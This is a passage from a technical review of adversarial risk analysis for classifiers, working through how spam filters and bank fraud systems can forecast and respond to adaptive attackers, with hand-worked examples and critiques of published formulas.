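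For that situation, Rios Insua and colleagues have a template in which the defender forecasts the attack under each of her options and compares the options on that basis. The bank that committed to accepting about a quarter of large payments profited from the effect of its choice on the attack. ACRA would not find that policy, because it gives no reason to randomise except at a tie and leaves out how a rule influences the people trying to beat it. But the template needs a forecast for every rule under consideration, which is impractical for a filter with many words. Forecasting once and then deciding case by case is a reasonable compromise where attackers learn slowly.

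### Attacks on innocent instances

The attacker in an availability attack may want false alarms. If he can alter legitimate messages on their way to the filter, the innocent term needs the same treatment as the malicious one. Naveiro and colleagues replace p_C(x' | −) with

Σ_{x in O(x')} p_C(x → x' | x, −) p_C(x | −)

and the same sum takes its place in t. The threshold then depends on the attacker too, so a mistake about him can distort both sides of the comparison. The classifier also has to ask what he gains from a false alarm, which the basic model sets at zero.

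The formula could also apply where nobody is hostile but people still change innocent instances. A company may reword its newsletter because a spam filter keeps catching it, and honest customers may split a payment that their bank has refused. The email provider or bank could estimate how often this happens from past behaviour, if it has records of what people first tried to send.

### More classes and more attackers

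A bank may want to distinguish stolen cards from investment scams, since it would respond to them differently. Naveiro Flores writes the rule for any number of malicious and innocent classes. For each malicious class, the rule sums over possible originals using that class's attack probabilities, while each innocent class keeps its clean distribution. The classifier then compares the expected utilities of all the verdicts, because a single threshold can't decide among more than two classes.

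The attacker's aims also become more complicated. He may want the bank to misclassify a scam in any way, or to mistake it for one particular kind of ordinary payment. A common shortcut is to build a multi-class classifier from several binary ones, each separating one class from the rest or from one other class. Naveiro and colleagues warn that an adversary could easily exploit this, so the choice of underlying classifier matters more than it would without an adversary.

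They leave the case of several attackers open, but a simple version fits the rule as it stands. Suppose each fraud comes from one of several fraudsters who act independently. If q_j(x) is the probability that a malicious instance with original features x belongs to fraudster j, then

p_C(x → x' | x, +) = Σ_j q_j(x) p_j(x → x' | x, +)

where p_j is the forecast for that fraudster. The earlier forecast of 30% was a mixture of this sort. The weights depend on x because different groups may start from different kinds of fraud. The bank needs one forecast for each fraudster, although it could reduce the work by grouping people who behave alike.

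Fraudsters who share what they learn are harder to model. If one ring tests the bank's limits and sells the results, other rings' attacks depend on what it found, and forecasting each ring's attacks separately would miss that connection. Rios Insua and colleagues list cooperating attackers among the problems that still need work.

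## Modelling the fraudster's attack as a decision problem

The classification rule needs the probability that the attacker turns a malicious x into the x' that the classifier receives. With records of past attacks, this probability could be estimated by counting. Banks and colleagues give a formula that adds a small imaginary count to each action's real count and divides by the total. But a spam filter rarely has access to the message as it was before the spammer altered it, so there are few attacks to count. ACRA instead gets the probability from a model of the attacker's decision.

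### What the attacker maximises

The attacker has a malicious instance with features x. He chooses an attack a from A(x), the set of attacks that are feasible on x, which always includes doing nothing. His utility is u_A(y_C, +, a), and he doesn't know her verdict y_C in advance. If p is his probability that she says "malicious" on seeing a(x), his expected utility is

u_A(+, +, a) p + u_A(−, +, a) (1 − p)

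The first sign in each bracket is her verdict and the second is the true class. He may be unsure about p itself, so Naveiro and colleagues give him a probability density f_A(p | a(x)) and average over it:

∫ [u_A(+, +, a) p + u_A(−, +, a) (1 − p)] f_A(p | a(x)) dp = [u_A(+, +, a) − u_A(−, +, a)] p̄_a + u_A(−, +, a)

Here p̄_a is the mean of the density. The expression inside the integral is linear in p, so only the mean of the density affects the result. A spammer who puts the chance of a block at 60% acts the same way as one who thinks 30% and 90% are equally likely.

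Suppose a spammer gains 5 if his message passes, loses 5 if the filter blocks it, and loses another 0.5 for each word he adds. He thinks the filter will block the message with probability 0.9 as it stands and 0.6 if he adds "meeting". Sending the message unchanged has expected utility 5 − 10 × 0.9 = −4. Adding the word has expected utility 5 − 10 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −1.5, so he adds it.

Only the mean of the spammer's belief about p matters, because the model treats each instance as a separate decision. ACRA leaves out two cases where the spread of that belief also matters. A spammer who can send test messages, like the one in Lowd and Meek's study, learns more from a test when he is less sure of p. A spammer who sends a thousand copies of one message faces the same unknown p each time, so the spread matters if he cares about risk.

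### From his decision to her forecast

The classifier knows neither his utilities nor p̄_a. She describes what they might be with a random utility U_A and a random mean belief P_a. His best attack is then a random variable too:

A*(x, +) = the a in A(x) that maximises [U_A(+, +, a) − U_A(−, +, a)] P_a + U_A(−, +, a)

This is the random optimal attack, and the attack probability is the probability that it turns x into x'. Each attacker she can imagine has one best attack, so the probability reflects her uncertainty about which attacker she faces, not any randomising by the attacker.

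She estimates it with the Monte Carlo simulation described earlier. She draws utilities and beliefs for K imaginary attackers, finds the best attack for each, and calculates the share who turn x into x'. She has to run the simulation for every x in the originating set because each x has its own feasible attacks.

Rios and Rios Insua (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, discuss another way to turn an attacker's utilities into probabilities, an earlier proposal that made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility. They object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would certainly choose the best attack, however close the second best came. The proportional rule also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every utility would make all attacks look about equally likely without changing the attacker's preferences.

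The model assumes that the fraudster maximises expected utility, but *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* notes that this assumption describes people's behaviour badly in some situations. Banks and colleagues reply that the analyst can replace it, for instance with prospect theory, which models how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. In the simulation, only the method for finding the best attack would change.

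### Gains, losses and costs

Naveiro and colleagues build the random utility from what the attacker gains or loses by her verdict and what the attack costs him. They give his gain from a malicious instance that passes a gamma distribution, and do the same for his loss when she catches it. A gamma distribution has two parameters and can take many shapes, and an analyst can fit it from a best guess and an opinion about the spread. It also allows only positive values, so no simulated spammer loses by getting his message through. For a mean μ and variance σ², the parameters are

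shape = μ²/σ², rate = μ/σ²

The notation in the 2019 paper could cause errors in an implementation. The general account uses β for the rate of the gamma distribution, so the mean is α/β. The spam example has mean 5 and variance 0.01, which give a shape of 2,500 and a rate of 500, but the paper gives β = 0.002, which is the scale (1 divided by the rate). Entering 0.002 as the rate would simulate a spammer who expects to gain 1.25 million from each message. The example also assigns the gamma distributions to the symbol for utility, although they can only describe gains and losses before the conversion to utility, because that conversion makes every value positive.

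A variance of 0.01 around a mean of 5 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, so using this classifier means assuming that the spammer's gain is known to within a few per cent. A bank could estimate the fraudster's gain from the value of past frauds and would probably find a much wider spread.

In the spam example, the cost of an attack is the number of added words times a cost per word, which has a uniform distribution. Naveiro and colleagues don't argue for the uniform distribution. Its main advantage is that the classifier only has to give the lowest and highest plausible cost per word, which is often all she can do.

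In a later, simpler version, Gallego and colleagues scale the attacker's utilities from 0 to 1 and give them beta distributions. If the classifier knows only how he ranks the outcomes, she can discard any draw that breaks the ranking. The utility leaves out the cost of the attack and is zero when he fails. If there is only one innocent class, his expected utility is therefore his gain multiplied by his chance of passing, and the gain is the same for every attack. Gallego and colleagues don't mention that the gain then has no effect on which attack is best, so the classifier's uncertainty about it doesn't affect her forecast. Naveiro Flores presents both versions and recommends the gamma version to analysts who want to model costs explicitly.

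### Attitude to risk

To convert money into utility, Naveiro and colleagues assume that the attacker likes risk. If Y is his gain or loss and B is the cost of the attack, his utility is

exp(ρ(Y − B))

where ρ is positive and measures how strongly he likes risk. The classifier gives ρ a uniform distribution, between 0.4 and 0.6 in the spam example. At ρ = 0.5, an even chance of gaining 5 or losing 5 is worth as much to him as a certain gain of 3.6. Someone indifferent to risk would value that gamble at nothing.

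This affects which attacks he thinks are worthwhile. With gains and losses of 5 and a cost of 0.5 per word, a risk-neutral spammer adds a word if it raises his chance of passing by at least 5 percentage points. For the risk-seeking spammer, the cost divides his expected utility by e^0.25, or about 1.28, so the word has to make up for that factor. He therefore accepts a small increase when his chance of passing is low but requires a larger one when it is already fair. If his message has a 5% chance, he adds the word if it raises the chance to at least 6.6%. If it has a 50% chance, the word must raise it to at least 64%.

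The paper offers no evidence that fraudsters behave like this. A criminal who risks prison for a large prize may well like risk, but a ring that splits its thefts into many small ones seems to be avoiding it. The classifier can use the utility −exp(−ρ(Y − B)) for a risk-averse attacker and Y − B for a risk-neutral one. If she is unsure which kind she faces, she can draw the kind at random for each simulated attacker.

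The appropriate value of ρ also depends on the units. A value of 0.5 makes sense when gains are around 5. If the analyst kept that value but measured gains in pounds, and a typical fraud brought in £500, the utility of success would be e^250, a number with 109 digits, and almost any chance of success would justify almost any cost.

### His belief about detection

The classifier also needs a distribution for P_a, the attacker's mean probability that she will flag the instance. Naveiro and colleagues use a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and, like the gamma, has two parameters. If the classifier chooses a mean r and a variance v, the parameters are

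δ1 = [(1 − r)/v − 1/r] r², δ2 = δ1 (1/r − 1)

These simplify if we let n = r(1 − r)/v − 1, which measures how sure she is about his belief. Then δ1 = rn and δ2 = (1 − r)n. With r = 0.6 and v = 0.02, n is 11 and the parameters are 6.6 and 4.4.

The variance can't be too large. If both parameters fall below 1, the density has peaks at 0 and 1 and a dip in between, which Naveiro and colleagues say makes no sense in this context. They therefore require the density to be concave and keep the variance at or below

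Δ = min{ r²(1 − r)/(1 + r), r(1 − r)²/(2 − r) }

They then set v = kΔ, which leaves the classifier with one number k between 0 and 1 to express how unsure she is.

The first term in the minimum is the variance at which δ1 equals 1, and the second is the variance at which δ2 equals 1. The bound therefore keeps both parameters at 1 or above, which gives the density a single peak. "Concave" is the wrong word for this shape, because a narrow bell-shaped density is convex in its tails.

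The bound is also stricter than necessary to prevent a density that peaks at both ends. That shape occurs only if both parameters are below 1, so it would be enough to keep the larger one at 1 or above, by replacing the minimum with a maximum. The difference is largest when r is close to 0 or 1. At r = 0.5 both versions allow a uniform distribution. At r = 0.99 the published bound allows a standard deviation of at most 0.01, which makes the chance that the attacker puts his risk of detection below 60% about 1 in 10^22. With the maximum, that chance could be as high as 1%. A classifier who is nearly sure that a message is spam has little reason to be so sure that the spammer considers detection likely.

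Even a density with two peaks can be reasonable. The classifier's rule is deterministic, so she either always flags a given x' or never does. An attacker who has tested the filter thoroughly therefore has a belief close to 0 or 1. If the classifier knows he has tested it but doesn't know what he found, her own distribution for his belief should have peaks at both ends. A mixture of two beta distributions would express this.

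### What he thinks she thinks of him

The mean r is the hardest input to choose. To work out his chances, the attacker would have to solve the classifier's problem, which requires her class probabilities, feature distributions, utilities and forecast of his attacks. He has to guess all of these, and she has to estimate his guesses. She can make a fair attempt at most of them. For example, a spammer can train his own filter on public collections of email, and he knows that users hate to lose real mail. But her forecast of his attacks is the quantity she is trying to calculate, and to model his guess about it she must estimate what he thinks she expects him to do.

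In level-k thinking, an ordinary naive Bayes filter is at level 0 and Dalvi's spammer is at level 1. A filter that forecasts his attack is at level 2, and a spammer who realises that padding a message may arouse suspicion is at level 3. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019), an analyst who uses this approach tries to think one level deeper than her opponent.

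Each level adds work for the analyst. According to Banks and colleagues, she has to supply a utility function, a set of outcome probabilities and a forecast of the other side's move at each one. She can judge the first two directly, but to get the forecast she has to solve the next level, which needs the same three inputs again.

Rios and Rios Insua write this as a recursion that alternates between the two sides' decision problems. If the defender ends the recursion with a non-informative distribution, she must check how sensitive the result is to that choice.

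They illustrate this with the US Department of Homeland Security, which is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The department thinks a terrorist belongs to Class I with probability 0.8 and to Class II with probability 0.2. Class I can analyse the department's decision. The department has no idea how Class II would do that, but believes that this class puts the probability of marshals at around 0.75.

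For Class I, the calculation starts at the deepest level. The department doesn't know what probability of a hijacking the terrorist thinks it assumes, so it draws this probability from a uniform distribution. For each of 10,000 draws, it also draws the utilities and probabilities he might attribute to it, and works out whether it would choose marshals given those values. The share of draws in which it would is the mean of a beta distribution, with δ1 + δ2 = 10, for his probability that it chooses marshals. Next it simulates his decision 10,000 times, drawing his probability from that distribution. He tries to hijack a plane in 84% of the draws, compared with 39% for Class II. The overall probability of an attempted hijacking is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75, and the department's expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

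The example doesn't report a sensitivity check, but its utilities are enough to do one. If q is the probability of a hijacking attempt, the expected utility is 80 − 8q with marshals and 100 − 72q without them, so marshals are the better choice when q is above about 0.31. The Class I forecast would have to fall from 0.84 to below 0.31 to change the decision. Replacing the uniform distribution at the deepest level would change the decision only if it moved the forecast that far.

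Another way to model the growing doubt is to add some at every level. In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018), each simulated player takes a random action with a small probability, and the average of that probability can rise with the level.

In classification, the choice of which level gets the non-informative distribution matters. If the classifier puts a uniform distribution directly on the spammer's belief that she will flag each version of his message, her simulated spammers are as likely to think that "lottery" will help as that "meeting" will. Her forecast then ignores what she knows about which words look innocent and reflects only his costs. She does better to go one level deeper, modelling how he thinks the filter works and using the uniform distribution for what he thinks she expects him to do.

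### The shortcut

Naveiro and colleagues avoid the recursion by centring his belief on the classifier's own probability that the instance is malicious. For an attack that produces x', they take

r = p_C(+) Σ_{x in O(x')} p_C(x | +) / [p_C(+) Σ_{x in O(x')} p_C(x | +) + p_C(−) p_C(x' | −)]

The sum runs over the whole originating set, so the simulated spammer expects a filter that accounts for attacks. This makes him more sophisticated than Dalvi's spammer. The classifier can calculate r from quantities she already has, and the formula makes disguises that look innocent to her seem promising to him.

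The formula counts every possible original in full, as if the spammer were certain to turn each of them into x', but he can send each message in only one form. In the earlier example, the message contains ten of the 54 words the filter checks for and has 11 possible originals. Suppose each original is as likely to occur as spam as the message is to occur as legitimate mail, after allowing for how common each class is. The formula then gives r = 11/12, or 0.92. If the spammer chose at random among the 45 or 46 options for each original, the correct figure would be 0.19. The formula inflates the figure for every disguise, so it may still rank them correctly, but it exaggerates his fear of the filter. Gallego and colleagues avoid the double counting by averaging over possible originals with weights that add up to 1.

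She could also use the shortcut to estimate the attack probabilities, put these into the formula as weights, and repeat. Each round takes her up a level, but the process may never converge, just as Dalvi's spammers and filter kept alternating between the same two responses.

A more basic problem is that the attacker cares whether she will flag the instance, but the shortcut centres his belief about this on r, her probability that the instance is malicious. A mail filter that blocks messages only above a probability of 0.85 will always let through a message at 0.7, yet the shortcut gives the spammer an average belief of 0.7 that the message will be blocked. A bank with a threshold of 0.2 will always stop a payment at 0.3, but the shortcut gives the fraudster an average belief of only 0.3 that it will do so.

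The shortcut suits an attacker who can estimate the classifier's probability but considers every threshold from 0 to 1 equally likely, because his probability of detection is then exactly r. Most spammers surely know more than this, since a filter that blocked too much real mail would lose its users. To allow for that knowledge, the classifier can use the method from the marshals example. She samples what he might believe about her utilities and probabilities, works out whether she would flag x' in each sample, and centres the beta distribution on the share of samples in which she would.

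### One attacker or forty-five

The simulation also assumes that an attacker's errors about different attacks are independent. This assumption appears only in the routine at the end of the 2019 paper, which draws a fresh belief for each feasible attack by each simulated attacker. A spammer who is too optimistic about adding "meeting" is therefore no more likely to be too optimistic about adding "thesis". But real attackers make mistakes that apply to many attacks at once. For example, someone who underestimates how strict a filter is will underestimate it for every version of his message.

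The effect is small when there are few possible attacks but grows when many are nearly equivalent. Suppose a spammer can add any one of 44 words, none of which helps. He is risk-neutral, gains 1 if the message passes, and loses 0.1 if he adds a word. The classifier allows his estimate of the chance of passing to be anything from 0 to 1, for the original message and for each altered version. The forecast then depends on how these estimates are related to each other.

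| How the simulation draws his estimates | Probability that he leaves the message alone |
|---|---|
| One draw for all 45 versions | 1.00 |
| One draw for the original, one for all altered versions | 0.60 |
| A separate draw for each version | 0.12 |

With a separate draw for each version of the message, the spammer is almost always very optimistic about some word by chance. The more words there are, the more likely he is to add one, even though none of them helps. In ACRA's sum, this cuts the weight on unaltered spam from 1 to 0.12 and spreads the rest over 44 words at 0.02 each. Separate draws also obscure real differences between attacks. If one word were slightly better than the others, a single draw for all versions would make every spammer who adds a word choose that one, while separate draws would raise its weight only slightly above 0.02.

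Naveiro and colleagues say their filter has a low rate of false alarms partly because a spammer is very unlikely to leave spam unaltered when adding a word takes so little effort. The separate draws may also help keep the rate low.

The printed routine also draws the spammer's utilities separately for each attack, with a new gain, loss, cost and value of ρ each time, so one spammer can have 45 different attitudes to risk. This is harder to defend than separate beliefs, because utilities calculated with different values of ρ are on different scales and can't meaningfully be compared. Suppose a spammer is certain that his message will pass whatever he does, gains 5 from it and pays 0.5 to add a word. He should leave the message alone, but if the simulation draws ρ separately for each of the 45 options, between 0.4 and 0.6, he adds a useless word in about 68% of the draws. This happens because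 one of the 44 words gets a high ρ, which inflates its utility.

The classifier can easily correct that part by drawing the gain, the loss, the cost per word and ρ once for each simulated attacker, before comparing his attacks. Rios and Rios Insua do this in their simulations, drawing one complete set of utilities and probabilities each time. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) expresses the same idea by letting one random quantity, possibly with several components, determine both the attacker's utility function and his probabilities. The general theory also allows this, since Banks and colleagues define the random utilities and beliefs jointly and don't require them to be independent.

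Using a single draw for all of the spammer's beliefs would overcorrect, because spammers also misjudge particular words. The classifier could draw one error for how strict he thinks the filter is, apply it to every version of the message, and add a smaller, separate error for each word. She would then have one more input to judge, the likely size of each error, but she can base that judgement on how he learns about the filter. A spammer who has only heard rumours probably misjudges its overall strictness, while one who has sent many test messages will know that fairly well and be wrong mainly about the words he hasn't tried.

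## A payment fraud example worked by hand

This example applies the whole method to an invented bank, using simple arithmetic. The bank sorts payments into high (H), medium (M) and low (L) amounts and knows nothing else about them. Two per cent are fraudulent, so 10,000 payments contain 200 frauds and 9,800 honest payments. Before any attack, they divide as follows:

| Amount | Share of frauds | Share of honest payments | Frauds | Honest payments | Probability of fraud |
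|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.70 | 0.05 | 140 | 490 | 0.222 |
| M | 0.20 | 0.15 | 40 | 1,470 | 0.026 |
| L | 0.10 | 0.80 | 20 | 7,840 | 0.003 |

Real fraud is much rarer than in this example. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which covers the European Economic Area, counts about 17 million frauds among 111 billion card payments in 2024, or 0.015%. At that rate, only about one high payment in 470 would be fraudulent. It is more realistic to treat the 10,000 payments as ones that a first check has already picked out. The example's tilt of fraud towards larger amounts is plausible, since the average fraudulent card payment was €76 and the average card payment about €36.

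A missed fraud costs the bank 20, whatever its amount, and a false alarm costs 1. Correct decisions cost nothing. By the earlier threshold rule, the bank should block a payment when its probability of fraud exceeds 1/21, or about 0.048.

The bank should block payments of a given size when they include more than one fraud for every 20 honest payments. The threshold is 24.5 frauds among the high payments, 73.5 among the medium ones and 392 among the low ones. There are only 200 frauds in total, so the bank should accept low payments whatever it believes about the fraudster. If it ignores the fraudster, it blocks high payments and accepts medium and low ones.

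### The fraudster's choice

The fraudster can turn a high payment into a medium one or leave it alone. A fraud that gets through is worth 10 to him, and one that the bank blocks is worth −5. The change costs him b, which includes the money he gives up by taking a smaller amount. Let pH and pM be his own probabilities that the bank will block a high and a medium payment. He is neutral towards risk, so his expected utilities are

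leave it high: 10(1 − pH) − 5pH = 10 − 15pH

make it medium: 10(1 − pM) − 5pM − b = 10 − 15pM − b

He makes the change when 15(pH − pM) is greater than b.

The bank knows none of these beliefs or costs for certain. To keep the example short, we assume the bank takes pM to be 0.1, gives pH a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.8, and thinks b is equally likely to be 3 or 6, independently of pH. A fraudster with pH = 0.4, for example, expects to gain 4.5 from the change, so he makes it if its cost b is 3 but not if b is 6.

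If b is 3, he attacks when pH is above 0.3, which covers five sixths of the range. If b is 6, pH has to be above 0.5, which covers half of it. The attack probability is therefore

½ × 5/6 + ½ × 1/2 = 2/3

With more attacks and more uncertain quantities, the bank would have to estimate this by simulation.

If the bank replaced each uncertain quantity with its average, it would forecast an attack every time. The average pH is 0.5 and the average b is 4.5, and a fraudster with those values gains 6 from the change and pays 4.5. Because pH is always above pM, the bank would make the same forecast if it left out the cost of the change, as Gallego and colleagues do in their simpler version of the attacker's utility.

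### Three forecasts and three rules

The bank can now correct its counts. If the fraudster changes two thirds of his 140 high payments, about 47 stay high and 93 join the 40 frauds that were already medium.

| Forecast | Frauds among H | Probability of fraud, H | Frauds among M | Probability of fraud, M | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He never attacks | 140 | 0.222 | 40 | 0.026 | Block H |
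| He attacks with probability 2/3 (ARA) | 46.7 | 0.087 | 133.3 | 0.083 | Block H and M |
| He always attacks | 0 | 0 | 180 | 0.109 | Block M |

The last rule lets the largest payments through, because a bank that is certain of the attack takes every high payment to be honest.

With the ARA forecast, the bank blocks about 11 honest medium payments for each medium fraud it catches. That is worthwhile because a missed fraud costs as much as 20 false alarms. But the bank now blocks 20% of honest payments, up from 5%, so a real bank would want to be sure that a false alarm costs as little as the example assumes.

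### What each rule costs

Suppose the bank ignores the fraudster and he never attacks. It blocks 490 honest payments and misses 60 frauds, the 40 medium ones and the 20 low ones. The total cost is 490 + 20 × 60 = 1,690, or 0.169 per payment. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| The bank's rule | Cost per payment if he never attacks | If he attacks 2/3 of the time | If he always attacks |
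|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore him (block H) | 0.169 | 0.356 | 0.449 |
| ARA (block H and M) | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Assume a certain attack (block M) | 0.467 | 0.280 | 0.187 |

The ARA rule is best only in the middle column. If the fraudster never attacks, blocking medium payments causes 1,470 false alarms and prevents only 40 frauds, which would have cost 800. The difference of 670 accounts for the extra 0.067 per payment. If he always attacks, blocking high payments causes 490 false alarms and prevents no fraud, which accounts for the extra 0.049.

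The bank could avoid these losses only if it knew the true attack rate when it chose its rule. ARA gives it the lowest expected cost given the information it has. This holds even if there is just one fraudster, who either always attacks or never does. The bank then assigns probability 2/3 to the last column and 1/3 to the first. The weighted average of those two columns is the middle column, so the ARA rule is the best choice in advance, although one of the other two rules will certainly look better afterwards.

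In that situation, the bank might pay to find out which kind of fraudster it faces. It would then choose the best rule in each case, and its expected cost would be (0.169 + 2 × 0.187)/3 = 0.181. The information is therefore worth up to 0.055 per payment, if the fraudster does not react to the bank's new rule. Dritsoula and colleagues use their game to study a similar decision: whether a defender should invest in a new sensor to learn more about the attacker.

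Blocking both H and M is the cheapest rule for any attack rate between 0.24 and 0.825, so the bank's forecast of 2/3 could be well off without changing the decision. If the bank learned that b was 3, its forecast would rise to 5/6 (0.833), just above the upper limit, and it should start letting high payments through. The switch would save only 0.002 per payment.

The example makes ARA look better than it should in one respect, because the forecast gives it no advantage here over a worst-case defence. The ARA rule costs 0.236 in every column, since the fraudster can only move a payment from one blocked amount to another, and a bank guarding against the worst case would choose the same rule. The two approaches would differ if, for instance, the bank had good evidence that fewer than a quarter of high frauds become medium. ARA would then recommend blocking only H.

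### When the fraudster learns the rule

So far the fraudster has acted on the mistaken belief that the bank blocks one medium payment in ten. Under the ARA rule, it blocks them all. Changing a high payment to medium leaves him with −5 − b, which is worse than the −5 he would get by leaving it high, so he has a strong reason to find out what went wrong.

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) describes how an adversary might respond to a regulator that can freeze accounts. He takes the lowest risk score among the frozen accounts as the threshold. He can then split his transfers, change their timing, use different intermediaries or open new accounts, but his costs grow the further he moves from what he would prefer to do. The fraudster in the example has an easier task, because he can learn from a few attempts at each amount that only low payments get through.

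Suppose it costs the fraudster twice as much to turn a high payment into a low one as into a medium one, so the cost is either 6 or 12. Even at 12 he ends up with −2, which is better than −5, so he makes all 140 high payments low. The bank now misses 160 frauds, and its cost per payment rises from 0.236 to 0.516. If it accepted every payment, its cost would be only 0.400. If the fraudster also made his 40 medium frauds low, the bank's cost would rise to 0.596.

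The bank's best reply is now to accept every payment. Low payments now contain 160 frauds among 8,000, a probability of 0.02, which is still below the threshold. Medium payments contain too few frauds to justify blocking them, and high payments contain none. Once the fraudster notices that the bank accepts everything, he stops paying for disguises and leaves his payments high. The bank goes back to blocking high payments, he switches to medium, the bank blocks medium payments instead, and he returns to high. The two sides then repeat these four moves indefinitely.

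If the fraudster always learns the rule before he acts, blocking H costs the bank 0.449, blocking M costs 0.467 and blocking both costs 0.516. Accepting everything costs 0.400, the least of the fixed rules, and the bank can reduce its cost further only by making its decisions unpredictable.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion for a Bayesian game, in which equilibria exist only if both sides randomise. They illustrate this with simulations that include card fraud, using distributions from a public real-world dataset.

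Suppose both sides know that it costs the fraudster 3 to make a high payment medium and 6 to make it low. In equilibrium, the bank blocks 40% of high payments and 20% of medium ones at random. A high payment is then worth 4 to the fraudster whether he leaves it alone, makes it medium or makes it low. He leaves 17.5% of his high payments alone, makes 23.9% medium and makes the rest low, which puts the numbers of high and medium frauds exactly at the bank's thresholds for blocking. At those thresholds, the bank does equally well by blocking or accepting, so its cost is 0.400, the same as if it accepted every payment.

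As in the earlier Stackelberg game, the bank can do better by committing to a slightly different rule that the fraudster can see. If it blocks just under 40% of high payments, he prefers to leave all his high payments unchanged, and the bank's cost falls to about 0.321. This also works if his costs are 6 and 12, since he then has even less reason to change his payments. But he has to believe the bank will keep to those percentages, because once every fraudster leaves his payments high, the bank would be tempted to block all high payments.

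### Forecasting again

In practice, some fraudsters will have learned the rule and others won't. Suppose those who have learned it make their high payments low, while the rest behave as the bank first forecast. The bank can repeat the calculation with a mixture of the two groups. It should keep blocking both H and M until about 47% of the high frauds come from people who know the rule. Between 47% and 64% it should block only M, and above 64% it should accept everything. The last two policies won't work for long, because each stops blocking an amount that the informed fraudsters will then start using again.

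To estimate that percentage, the bank needs recent evidence. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system that combines several classifiers, updates their weights as new confirmed cases arrive, and can give recent cases more weight. But confirmation takes time, and Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) point out in *SR-Fraud* that fraudsters adapt before the labels needed for retraining are ready. If the invented bank handled 10,000 payments a day and waited 30 days for labels, the switch to low payments would cost it an extra 84,000 before it could confirm what had happened.

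Tan and colleagues try to close part of this gap with a language model that scores each payment in light of recent activity. A second model later analyses confirmed errors and proposes corrections, which the system adopts only if a separate check finds that the data support them. On production payment data, the full system detected fraud better than the first model alone and detected an emerging burst of fraud.

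The invented bank also has a simpler clue that needs no labels. When the fraudster moves all his high payments, the number of high payments falls from 630 to 490 in every 10,000. The standard deviation of that number is about 24, so the fall would be hard to miss. The bank can tell where the frauds went from the number of medium payments, which rises from 1,510 to 1,650 if he made them medium and doesn't change if he made them low. If he made them low, the number of low payments rises from 7,860 to 8,000, which is less than 2% and much easier to overlook. These comparisons assume that honest customers keep spending as before, so the bank would have to allow for holidays and sales before treating a change as a sign of fraud.

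## Applying the method to a spam filter

The invented bank example had one feature with three possible values. Naveiro and colleagues tried ACRA on real email, where each message has 54 features and the spammer can choose among dozens of attacks. They used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 messages, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded only whether each word appears in a message.

The legitimate messages came from people's own work and personal mail, so the name "george" and the area code "650" are signs of a legitimate message (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 2022, *SPAM E-mail Database*). Adding these words would help a spammer a lot, but an outsider could hardly guess them. The simulated spammer doesn't need to guess, because he works from the filter's own word statistics.

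### The attack and its possible originals

The spammer can add at most one of the 54 words and cannot remove any. If his message contains m of them, he can leave it alone or add one of the 54 − m missing words, which gives him 55 − m options. A received message with m of the words has m + 1 possible originals.

With naive Bayes as the base, ACRA's sum over these originals becomes quite simple. Let θ_w be the share of spam that contains the word w. Because naive Bayes treats words as independent, taking w out of a message multiplies its probability among spam by (1 − θ_w)/θ_w. The odds that a received message x' is spam are therefore

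ACRA odds = naive Bayes odds × [π_0 + Σ_w π_w (1 − θ_w)/θ_w]

where the sum runs over the words in x'. Here π_0 is the probability that a spammer whose message is x' leaves it alone, and π_w is the probability that a spammer whose message is x' without w adds w.

If "george" appears in 1% of spam, for example, it adds 99π_w to the bracket. If half the spammers with such a message would add "george", the odds of spam rise about 50-fold, which can cancel all the evidence against spam that naive Bayes takes from the word. If a message contains no word that a spammer would have added, its bracket is close to π_0. ACRA gives such a message lower odds of being spam than naive Bayes does, because most spam of that kind would have been altered before it arrived.

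These probabilities depend on how likely the spammer thinks he is to be caught. Naveiro and colleagues centre this belief on the shortcut described earlier, r, which is the probability that the received message is spam when every π in the formula above is set to 1. Every possible original then counts in full, so r is always at least as high as the naive Bayes probability.

### Running the experiment

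The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a random 75% of the messages in a training set and the rest in a test set, and train naive Bayes on the training set.
2. For each spam message in the test set, find the simulated spammer's best attack and apply it. Leave the legitimate messages alone.
3. Classify the original test set with naive Bayes, and the attacked one with both naive Bayes and ACRA.
4. Repeat 100 times with new splits and average the results.

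ACRA simulates 1,000 spammers for each possible original of each message. The next table compares the spammer who attacks the test set with the one ACRA models. The figures come from the paper and from the thesis by Naveiro Flores.

| | Spammer in the test | What ACRA assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the message passes | 5 | Gamma, mean 5, variance 0.01 |
| Loss if the filter blocks it | 5 | Gamma, mean 5, variance 0.01 |
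| Cost of adding a word | 0.5 | Uniform, 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Liking for risk, ρ | 0.5 | Uniform, 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Belief about being blocked | One fixed value per version | Beta, mean r, variance kΔ |

The bound Δ and the corrected gamma parameters are those given earlier, and k takes the values 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

The first of the filter's four utility settings is the 0-1 utility, with a threshold of 0.5. In the other three, a correct answer scores 1, missed spam −1 and a blocked legitimate message −2, −5 or −10, which raises the threshold to 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85. Since r doesn't depend on the filter's utilities, the simulated spammer attacks the same way under all four settings, even though a higher threshold would let more of his mail through unaltered.

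### Which filter the spammer is trying to beat

Naveiro and colleagues describe the spammer in the test as a worst case who knows the "true value" of his probability of being blocked. They don't explicitly say which filter that value refers to, but they do say that his parameters equal the means of the distributions ACRA assumes, and the mean of his assumed belief is r. So he appears to choose the attack that works best against r, which is neither naive Bayes's classification nor ACRA's.

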